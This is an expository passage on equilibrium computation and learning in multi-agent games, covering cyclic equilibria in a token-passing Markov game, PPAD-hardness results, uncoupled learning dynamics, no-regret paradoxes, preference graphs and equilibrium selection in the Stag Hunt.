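Shapley's method relies on every zero-sum matrix having a single value. A Stag Hunt has no single value, because its equilibria are worth 4, 2 and 1 to each player. A player choosing between stopping now for a payoff of 3 and continuing to a Stag Hunt needs to know which equilibrium to expect. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed Nash-Q, an algorithm that solves each matrix for a Nash equilibrium, but they could guarantee convergence only under restrictive conditions.

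Choosing an equilibrium is not the only difficulty. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Littman gave an example in which only one player acts in each state, so there is no matrix with several equilibria to choose from. Two players share a token. Whoever holds it either keeps it or sends it to the other, and $\gamma = 0.75$. The rewards are:

| | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
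|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the token | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends the token | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps the token | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends the token | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always keeps the token, player 1 should send it and collect 3 at every later step. If player 2 always sends it back, player 1 should keep it. Player 2, however, should send if player 1 sends and keep if player 1 keeps. So no pair of deterministic choices is stable for both possible holders of the token. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

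Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different stationary equilibrium. A counterpart to this one comes from raising four of the rewards by 0.25: player 1's for sending the token and for player 2 keeping it, and player 2's for sending the token and for player 1 keeping it. Both players then send with probability 1/2. Yet the equilibrium Q-values in the two games are identical:

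| | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the token | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends the token | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps the token | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends the token | 3 | 4 |

An algorithm that stores only Q-values cannot distinguish the two games, so no rule for turning those values into probabilities gives the right equilibrium in both.

Passing values backwards through the first game also fails to produce a stationary policy, because the best choices cycle every five steps. In order of play, player 1's choices are keep, send, send, keep and keep, while player 2's are send, send, keep, keep and keep. Each choice applies only if the player holds the token at that step. If both players follow this schedule forever, neither can gain by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a schedule a cyclic equilibrium.

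A player who starts with the token earns more in the cyclic equilibrium than in the stationary one, wherever play begins in the cycle. Player 1 gets at least 5.1 and player 2 at least 4.2, instead of 4 each. An analyst who looks only for stationary equilibria would miss these higher payoffs.

### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

Equilibria can be hard to compute when players have mixed interests, even in a game with a single state. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. Computer scientists place this kind of problem in the complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in the 1990s.

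The standard problem in PPAD is END-OF-LINE. It involves $2^n$ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Two small circuits compute the previous and the next point for any given point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the line has to stop somewhere, but following it could take up to $2^n$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ when $n = 100$. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for END-OF-LINE, and no polynomial-time algorithm for END-OF-LINE is known.

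Two groups (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou; Chen, Deng and Teng) published proofs in 2009 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is PPAD-hard, even with two players. Finding an approximate equilibrium is still hard if the permitted error has to shrink as the game grows.

Equilibria are easier to compute if a fixed error is allowed. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a new polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. This guarantee is weak, because 0.31 is nearly a third of the payoff range. Reaching any smaller fixed error takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for $n$ actions per player. For 1,000 actions, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, ignoring constants.

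### Correlation helps in a matrix but not with states

Coarse correlated equilibria of a matrix game are easy to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities $p(\mathbf{a})$ of the cells, and the condition that player $i$ gains nothing by committing to action $a'$ is

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} p(\mathbf{a}) \left[ u_i(a', a_{-i}) - u_i(\mathbf{a}) \right] \leq 0.$$

These conditions are all linear in $p$, so a linear program can find a solution. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which makes each cell's probability a product of two unknowns.

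Correlation does not simplify Markov games in the same way if the equilibrium must be stationary, meaning that the mediator uses the same distribution over joint actions every time play reaches a given state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even approximately, with two players who take turns and a constant discount factor. The effect of a recommendation depends on the recommendations in later states, including the same state if play returns to it. The equilibrium conditions therefore multiply unknown probabilities together and are no longer linear.

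When players take turns, the mediator also has nothing to correlate. Only one player acts in each state, so only that player's probabilities matter, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium that holds from every state is a Nash equilibrium. In the token game, the only such equilibrium has the players randomising with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12.

The same game shows how researchers prove hardness. Player 2 has an incentive to copy player 1's choice, and player 1 has an incentive to do the opposite of player 2's. These incentives act like two logic gates connected in a loop. The proofs connect many such gates into a generalised circuit, whose nodes have values between 0 and 1. Each gate sets one node's value based on others, for example by copying, adding or comparing them, and the connections may form loops. There is always an assignment of values that satisfies every gate, but finding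 even an approximate one is PPAD-hard. If the probabilities of actions represent the nodes' values, finding an equilibrium also solves the circuit.

### One player in control of the transitions

These results do not depend on players taking turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) showed this using games in which both players' actions affect the rewards but only one player, the controller, determines the next state. A coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness of computing Nash equilibria does not simply carry over.

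In the hardness proof, the second player earns 1 whenever its action matches the controller's, so it has an incentive to copy. The controller's immediate reward depends mainly on the second player's action, so the controller chooses its own action mainly for its effect on which state comes next. With suitable values for those next states, the controller acts like a logic gate. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard even with two actions per player. It becomes easy if the controller has no influence on the rewards. The analyst can then compute a coarse correlated equilibrium among the other players in each state and solve an ordinary single-agent problem for the controller.

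### Which results needed a conjecture

These hardness results use two definitions of equilibrium. In a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whichever state play starts from. The weaker definition limits only the average gain across starting states. If 1,000 starting states are equally likely and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a policy still meets the weaker definition when a player could gain 0.5 by deviating if play starts in one of 20 of those states, and nothing if it starts in any other.

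This tolerance is a problem for the proofs because the gates represented by those 20 states could all fail. Researchers therefore also needed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) formulates it as the claim that finding an approximate solution to a generalised circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail.

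OpenAI proved the conjecture in a manuscript dated 25 September 2026, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, note that the proof covers the original, stronger form, in which a problem is translated into such a circuit and the circuit's size grows only slightly faster than the problem's. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

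The conjecture has several versions, and Farina and colleagues assumed one about a simpler type of circuit. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the versions for the two types of circuit are equivalent, so OpenAI's theorem applies to both. The results for stationary coarse correlated equilibria in two-player games are now as follows:

| Permitted gain | From every starting state | On average over starting states |
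|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as the game grows | PPAD-hard, without the conjecture | PPAD-hard, without the conjecture |
| Fixed constant | PPAD-hard, without the conjecture | PPAD-hard, through the conjecture that OpenAI proved |

The table applies to turn-based games and to games with a single controller. OpenAI's theorem changes only the bottom-right entry. All four results still depend on the unproven assumption that PPAD has no fast algorithm.

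Estimates of exactly how long these problems take rest on a different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. It holds that solving END-OF-LINE takes time exponential in the size of its circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, for some fixed error, the $n^{\log n}$ running time is close to the best possible. Deng and colleagues proved a similar bound, under the same assumption, for games with more players. For a suitable fixed number of players, their bound holds even if 90% of the players are allowed to gain more than 0.99 by changing strategy and the rest up to 0.99.

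In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the better-known exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a different problem, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Claude, an Anthropic model, also produced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues explain that these algorithms do not directly contradict the hypothesis for PPAD, because they reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, and the PPAD version already allows for such savings.

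The two hypotheses are still related, because the statement "this point is another end of a line" can be written as a 3-SAT problem of similar size. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT therefore also speed up END-OF-LINE. But if the exponent fell from $n$ to $n/\log n$, for example, a problem with $n$ = 1,000,000 would still take about $2^{50{,}000}$ steps. The lower bounds by Rubinstein and by Deng and colleagues therefore still hold under their original assumption. A larger improvement for 3-SAT could refute that assumption too.

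### Policies with a clock or a memory

The hardness results for coarse correlated equilibria apply to stationary policies. If a policy may also depend on the number of steps played so far, the backward method works again. The analyst picks a final step, uses linear programming to compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of each state's matrix at that step, and then does the same for each earlier step in turn. Each matrix uses only values from later steps, so no value depends on itself. Researchers call such a policy non-stationary because it can change with the step number, which doesn't imply that the agents are still learning.

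The drawback is a longer policy. Daskalakis and colleagues stop after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, since discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policy needs a separate rule for each of 461 steps, and the agents have to agree on which step they are at.

Learning such an equilibrium is harder when the agents don't know the rewards or the transitions. An earlier algorithm dealt with the agents' joint actions, so the number of samples it needed grew exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with eight moves each have about 1.07 billion joint actions but only 80 individual ones. Daskalakis and colleagues developed an algorithm for which the number of samples grows linearly with the number of agents, provided the agents share a source of randomness. Its guarantee holds only on average over starting states. No algorithm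 can guarantee good choices from every state, because exploration may never reach some of them.

V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, avoids joint actions in a different way. For each state and step, every agent keeps an estimate of the state's value and a set of weights on its own actions. It raises the weights of actions that turn out well. After training, the agents use shared randomness to pick a past episode in which they were in the same state at the same step. They act as they did then and, at the next step, choose again from the episodes that came before that one. Their actions therefore depend on earlier draws as well as on the current state. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the agents must keep records of their training to follow it.

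A third option is for the mediator to randomise only once, before play begins. A shared seed selects a stationary policy for each player, which the player follows throughout. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full matrix of policies, the matrix that empirical games approximate. Farina and colleagues point out that learners can compute one efficiently in games with a single controller. In these same games, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the mediator must draw afresh in each state.

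Backward induction with a clock also leaves out equilibria that depend on memory, such as grim trigger. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicts defection in every round. To find out whether agents could sustain cooperation, an analyst has to add the relevant history to the state, and the number of states then grows quickly.

### Games with a potential

Some classes of game are easier even for stationary policies. In a Markov potential game, a single function $\Phi$ tracks every player's incentives. If player $i$ alone switches from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, its own value changes by the same amount as the potential, whatever the starting state:

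$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \Phi^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - \Phi^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s).$$

The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward, where the shared value is the potential $\Phi$. Every profitable deviation raises $\Phi$, so players who improve one at a time can never return to an earlier combination of policies. A combination that maximises $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium. In 2021, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents in such games can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time by simultaneously making small improvements to their own policies.

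A high potential can be bad for the players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where switching to defection always gains the defector 1, the potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 if one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Players who keep improving their own payoffs therefore reach the worst joint outcome. In a Stag Hunt, they can end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

Checking each state separately is also not enough, because a game can lack a potential even when every state has one. In the token game, only one player acts in each state, so that player's payoff is a potential for the state. The whole game has no potential. If both players start by keeping the token, player 1 gains by switching to sending, then player 2 gains by switching to sending, then player 1 gains by switching back to keeping, and then player 2 gains by switching back too. A potential would have to rise at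 each of these four steps and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

### What hardness implies for a particular system

PPAD-hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every game, unless all problems in PPAD have fast algorithms. It does not show that any particular game is hard. The hard games in the proofs are large networks of gates with carefully chosen rewards, and a model of two trading programs or two warehouse robots is unlikely to look like one. The token game has the same kind of loop but can be solved by hand. For small games, an exponential algorithm may be good enough.

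Checking whether policies form an equilibrium is also much easier than finding one. If the trained policies depend only on the state and the states can be listed, an analyst can compute in polynomial time how much each agent could gain by deviating. When there are too many states to list, their number may be a more serious obstacle than PPAD-hardness.

A learning rule is an algorithm, so unless all PPAD problems have fast algorithms, no efficient learning rule can reach a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in every two-player Markov game. An analyst therefore cannot assume that learning agents will reach one without evidence about the particular game or learning rule.

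## What agents reach when they learn at the same time

Agents that learn at the same time may never settle on an equilibrium, even in a game small enough to solve by hand. They can circle around an equilibrium, drift away from it, or settle on one that is worse for every agent than another equilibrium. The outcome depends on the payoffs, the learning rule and often the starting point.

### Learning against a moving target

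Finding a best response to fixed partners is an ordinary learning problem, but it becomes non-stationary when the partners are learning too. As Garrido-Merchán explains, more data then does not bring the agent closer to a fixed answer. Stored experience goes out of date because it records how the partners behaved under policies they no longer use. The agent's value estimates average over those past policies and may not describe any partner it will meet.

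Suppose an agent in the Stag Hunt learns from its last 10,000 rounds, exploring both actions at a steady rate. Its partner cooperated in all of those rounds and then switches to defecting for good. After 2,000 more rounds, the partner cooperated in 80% of the rounds in the agent's memory. The agent therefore values cooperation at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and defection at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and mostly cooperates, although cooperating now earns 0 and defecting earns 1. It doesn't value defection more highly until 5,000 rounds after the partner's switch.

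Some training methods use value estimates that take every agent's actions as input. The agent can then separate the rewards it earned with a cooperating partner from those it earned with a defecting one, instead of averaging them together. But the partner's policy still changes, so old data still doesn't reflect its current behaviour.

### Cycling around an equilibrium

In one of the simplest games that produce a cycle, player 1 picks a number $x$ and loses $xy$, while player 2 picks a number $y$ and gains $xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Each player repeatedly takes a gradient step of 0.1, which means that it moves its number in the direction that raises its own payoff, by 0.1 times the slope:

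$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1x.$$

After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is

$$(x - 0.1y)^2 + (y + 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

With a step of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Each player's step would be an improvement if the other player kept the same strategy, but together the steps move the players in a widening spiral around the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. The squared distance grows by about 87% per lap with a step of 0.1, and by about 6.5% with a step of 0.01.

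The players' average position gets much closer to the equilibrium than their current position does. Players who start at (1, 1) complete their first lap in 63 steps. By then their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1.41 to 1.93, but the average of all the positions they visited is only 0.08 away from it, because points on opposite sides cancel out.

In two-player zero-sum matrix games, low regret guarantees that the averages approach equilibrium. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average strategies, $u$ the row player's payoff function and $v$ its average payoff. If each player's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, then

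$$\max_{x'} u(x', \bar{y}) \leq v + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \min_{y'} u(\bar{x}, y') \geq v - \varepsilon.$$

Neither player could therefore gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the pair of average strategies. The argument works because one player's gain is the other's loss, and it holds even if the current strategies keep changing.

In Garrido-Merchán's first example, two players of matching pennies used fictitious play, responding to each other's average past behaviour. After 20,000 rounds, each had played heads 50.25% of the time. Yet in every round each player chose one side with certainty, so an opponent who knew the choice could have won every time. In his second example, two players of rock-paper-scissors used multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies the weight on each action by a factor that rises with its payoff. Over 2,000 steps, one player's probability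 of playing rock fell from 0.40 to 0.14 as both strategies moved away from equilibrium. The players' average rewards stayed near zero, so a plot of rewards would have looked like convergence.

The final version of an agent trained by self-play may therefore be much easier to exploit than the average of all its versions. A developer can use the average by keeping the old policies and drawing one at random for each episode, or by training a network to imitate all past play, as neural fictitious self-play does.

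Another option is to change the update. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then uses them to move from the original point. In the game with payoffs of $xy$, this shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1% per step. Players who start at a distance of 1.41 are at 0.52 after 200 steps, whereas ordinary gradient steps would have taken them to 3.83.

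When interests are mixed, even the averages can fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a 3×3 game. One version has these payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability and get an average payoff of 1 each. If both are playing A, the column player gains by switching to B, the row player then gains by following, and so on around a cycle of six cells. Under fictitious play, each stay in a cell lasts longer than the one before, so the average frequency of each action keeps swinging. The players do better by cycling than they would at the equilibrium, because every cell on the cycle gives them a combined payoff of 3 instead of 2.

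*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a polynomial-time test for whether a cycle like this is stable, meaning that players who start nearby end up following it. The paper proves that a cycle is stable under a continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. The replicator dynamic is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff.

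### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to keep the others indifferent between their actions, so the probabilities depend on the others' payoffs, which a learner usually doesn't know. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's updates depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function, but not on the others' payoff functions. They proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

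The theorem covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time, respond smoothly to the current strategies and have no other memory. It also requires that small displacements from the equilibrium decay exponentially. It doesn't assume that the players are rational, or even that they try to raise their payoffs.

One of the proofs uses a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players sit in a circle and choose heads or tails, and each earns 1 if its choice differs from the next player's. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. Now suppose player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, earns slightly more from one kind of mismatch than from the other. In the new equilibrium, player 1 must play heads with probability 0.51, say, to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two still toss fair coins. A rule that converges in this new game must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51.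 Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at 0.51 in the original game when the others toss fair coins.

The same argument applies to every player and to every probability close to 1/2. If only one player drifts away from the equilibrium, its own rule does not push it back. This means the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal. The growth rates of small displacements add up to the sum of that diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative. The required kind of stability requires all of them to be negative, so the equilibrium does not have it.

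Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. They suggest that some coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players can get around the theorem by using randomness and memory. If a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, players who remember the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. Each player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. Once the players have played an equilibrium twice in a row, they all keep playing it.

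Remembering only one round is enough in two-player games without payoff ties, but *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) explains that it is not enough for every 3×3 game. Even without ties, it fails in some games with three players and three actions each. For mixed equilibria, Garrido-Merchán notes that no uncoupled rule with limited memory of past rounds brings the players' probabilities to equilibrium in every game.

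The two-round rule searches by trial and error, which can be extremely slow. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations of actions to try. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that when each player has two actions, any uncoupled rule, not just this one, can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of players, even to get within a fixed error of equilibrium.

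Learners can also keep internal variables besides their current strategies, such as a running record of recent payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some learning rule with such variables reaches it from nearby starting points. But no single rule of this kind works for all such games.

### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

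Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover rules that can use every player's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are games in which even these rules must fail if they are deterministic, have no memory and change the strategies continuously. The proof uses a 3×3 variant of rock-paper-scissors from Kohlberg and Mertens, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole but the space of all strategy pairs does not, so no such rule can smoothly draw the whole space onto the loop. From some starting points, the players must therefore cycle, come to rest at a point that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

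The failure depends on what counts as convergence. A rule that heads straight for one particular equilibrium always reaches it, even in this game, but Milionis and colleagues exclude such a rule because it moves players away from the other equilibria on the loop. They also proved a version of their result for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 9% of the payoff range. This version holds for many games close to the original one, and it also requires the rule to settle on the whole set of approximate equilibria, not just one of them.

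Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the 2022 theorem is less decisive than it seems. The theorem's game is degenerate, meaning its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences in the payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for those they describe two families of rules that converge. One moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium. The other divides the strategy space into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and moves towards the equilibrium of the current region.

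But these rules are hard to compute. Players must know the direction of an equilibrium to take even one step straight towards it. Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium on a given line, so a fast way to compute the direction would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. If the other family could be computed quickly, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which would be equally surprising.

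They conjecture that the same is true in general, and that if some rule converged in every game and each of its steps were fast to compute, all PPAD problems would have fast algorithms. The conjecture is still open. Known hardness results don't settle it, because such a rule might need exponentially many steps. They did prove a partial result. If some rule had a fast-to-compute measure of progress that fell at every step until equilibrium, PPAD would equal CLS, a class that computer scientists believe to be smaller.

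Some learning processes can therefore converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. But nobody has found a practical one, and the results above make it unlikely that agents will converge by accident.

### What low regret allows

Nash equilibria are so hard to reach that researchers often aim instead for low regret, and so for coarse correlated equilibria, which agents can approach in any matrix game. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee excludes little.

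An agent can have negative regret even if it chooses a strictly dominated action in every round. For example, suppose two robots each drive to one of two charging docks, and each earns 1 if they arrive at the same dock and 0 otherwise. A robot can also drive with its brakes partly on, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. Braking is strictly dominated, because the same trip without braking always earns more. Suppose both robots always brake, and both go to dock 1 in odd rounds and dock 2 in even rounds. Each earns 0.9 per round. A robot that had instead driven to one dock every round without braking would have met the other in only half the rounds and earned an average of 0.5. Each robot's regret is therefore negative.

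In congestion games, players choose among resources, such as roads, that get worse as more players use them. Piliouras and colleagues proved that in some of these games, no-regret algorithms can play strictly dominated strategies in every round while their regret per round shrinks as fast as $1/T$ over $T$ rounds.

The researchers chose algorithms that would do this, and common algorithms may not. For example, a robot that used multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 would soon stop braking. Each round, the weight on a trip with braking would fall by 1% relative to the weight on the same trip without it, and after 1,000 rounds it would be less than 0.01% of that weight. So the theorem is a good reason not to treat low regret as proof of sensible behaviour, but it doesn't reliably predict what ordinary learners will do.

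Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. It would detect the robots' mistake, because replacing every braked trip with an unbraked one gains 0.1 per round. If every player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which never include strictly dominated actions.

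Agents that learn at the same time can behave unpredictably even when their regret per round falls towards zero. Piliouras and colleagues constructed games for six agents with two strategies each, split into two mirror-image groups of three. When the groups start with identical strategies, the replicator dynamic is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting point can lead to a very different path. Swap regret per round still falls at a rate of $1/T$, and the agents' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Random starting points would almost never be perfectly symmetric, but when the researchers added a little asymmetric noise, the agents still didn't settle down and ended up in different cycles depending on the exact noise.

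### Worst-case equilibria and the price of anarchy

Piliouras and colleagues also criticise the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games with linear costs, this ratio is provably at most 5/2. But the equilibria that reach 5/2 in the standard examples are unstable. They exist only because players are exactly indifferent between a good and a bad option, and learners who start nearby almost always move away.

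The ratio also changes if the same constant is added to every cost. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If they make the same choice, each has a cost of 101. If the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B, each has a cost of 100. If the row player chooses B and the column player chooses A, each has a cost of 1. Both outcomes in which the players choose differently are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 100. Adding 100 to every cost reduces the ratio to 200/101, or about 2, although it doesn't change either player's incentives.

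The 5/2 limit doesn't cover the original game because the theorem requires each cost formula to be non-negative even with no users. A cost of $2x - 1$ for $x$ users violates this requirement, although it is positive whenever anyone uses the resource. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such formulas are allowed. They also found that, in games like this example, learners with random starting strategies end up with an expected cost of at most twice the optimum, so the worst equilibrium is a poor guide to the cost they will incur.

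Learning can also lead to outcomes far worse than any equilibrium. Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is its share of the traffic raised to the power $p$. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and the delay is $(1/2)^p$, which is the lowest possible average. If the drivers react too strongly to delays, they can all move from one road to the other together, and each then faces a delay of 1. This is $2^p$ times the optimum, or 16 times when $p = 4$. The classical guarantees exclude this case by assuming learning rates low enough to prevent such jumps.

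### Predicting outcomes from the direction of improvement

If learners need not reach an equilibrium, analysts need another way to predict where they will go. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys one candidate, the preference graph. Each cell of the payoff table is a point in the graph. An arrow joins two cells if one player can move play between them by changing only its own action, and the arrow points to the cell that player prefers.

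A sink equilibrium is a set of cells in which players who follow the arrows can get from any cell to any other but cannot leave the set. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one sink equilibrium, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In matching pennies, all four cells form a single sink equilibrium, and in Shapley's game the six cells on the cycle do. Every matrix game has at least one, and a computer can find them in time almost proportional to the size of the table.

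Finding where learning ends up under the replicator dynamic means finding its attractors, the regions of strategy space that draw in all nearby paths and contain no smaller region that does so. Researchers hoped to use sink equilibria to identify these regions exactly. Biggar and Shames had shown that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, and conjectured that each contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this with games that have two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

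The graph can be misleading because each arrow represents a change by one player, whereas learners all adjust at the same time. Suppose two players would each gain by switching actions in some cell of a sink equilibrium. As both shift probability to their new actions, the cell where both have switched also gains probability, and that cell may lie outside the sink equilibrium. Their strategies can then follow a path that no sequence of arrows describes.

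Part of the original idea still holds. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in 2026 that whenever a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, as in Shapley's game, it determines an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the exact payoffs.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, studied a wider family of no-regret rules that includes the replicator dynamic. They proved that if a region of strategy space is stable under these rules, no arrow leads out of the set of cells that the region contains. The converse holds if the set consists of every combination of certain actions for each player, but not in general. In one of their three-player games, no arrow leads out of a set of cells, yet learners who start arbitrarily close to it drift away.

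To predict stability in such cases, an analyst needs to know the size of the gains and losses as well as their direction. Abbadi and colleagues provide a sufficient condition based on the payoffs. They also point out that when designers turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, two sets of rewards with the same ranking can lead learners to very different behaviour.

### Where learning does converge

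Cycles, chaos and dominated choices all occur in ordinary matrix games, with one state and a few actions per player. They make a static equilibrium unreliable as a forecast, but payoff tables are still useful. An analyst can combine the table with a learning rule to calculate the path the players will follow, as in the examples above.

For some classes of game, theorems guarantee where that path leads. Most of these come from Garrido-Merchán's survey of learning rules, and the result for 2×n games comes from Ulrich Berger:

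| Class of game | Learning rule | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Fictitious play or any no-regret rule | Average strategies, to equilibrium |
| Two-player zero-sum | Extragradient | Current strategies, to equilibrium |
| Potential | Players improve one at a time | Current strategies, to a pure equilibrium |
| Supermodular | Repeated best responses | Current strategies, to a pure equilibrium |
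| Monotone | Gradient steps of a suitable size | Current strategies, to the only equilibrium |
| Two players, one with only two actions | Fictitious play | Average strategies, to equilibrium |
| Any matrix game | Any no-regret rule | Frequencies of joint actions, to the set of coarse correlated equilibria |

In a supermodular game, a player gains more from raising its action when the others raise theirs, as when a shop finds a price rise more attractive because its rivals have raised their prices. In a monotone game, the pull towards the equilibrium overcomes any tendency to circle it. Among games with states, Markov potential games have a comparable guarantee.

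### Which equilibrium noisy learners reach

A guarantee of convergence does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the Stag Hunt, players who switch to better actions one at a time can end up all hunting stag or all hunting hare. If they keep making occasional mistakes, they can move between these equilibria, and in the long run may spend nearly all their time at one of them.

Garrido-Merchán calculates this for a version of the Stag Hunt in which a hare is always worth 3:

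| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

The players use log-linear learning. One player at a time reconsiders, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its payoff given what the other player is doing. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The long-run shares of time are as follows:

| $\beta$ | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare |
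|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As mistakes become rare, the players almost always hunt hare, although both would earn more from hunting stag. A player who wrongly leaves a stag hunt gets 3 instead of 4, while one who wrongly leaves a hare hunt gets 1 instead of 3. Players make a mistake less often when it loses them more, so hare hunting is harder to disrupt. Game theorists call the equilibrium that is harder to disrupt in this way risk-dominant.

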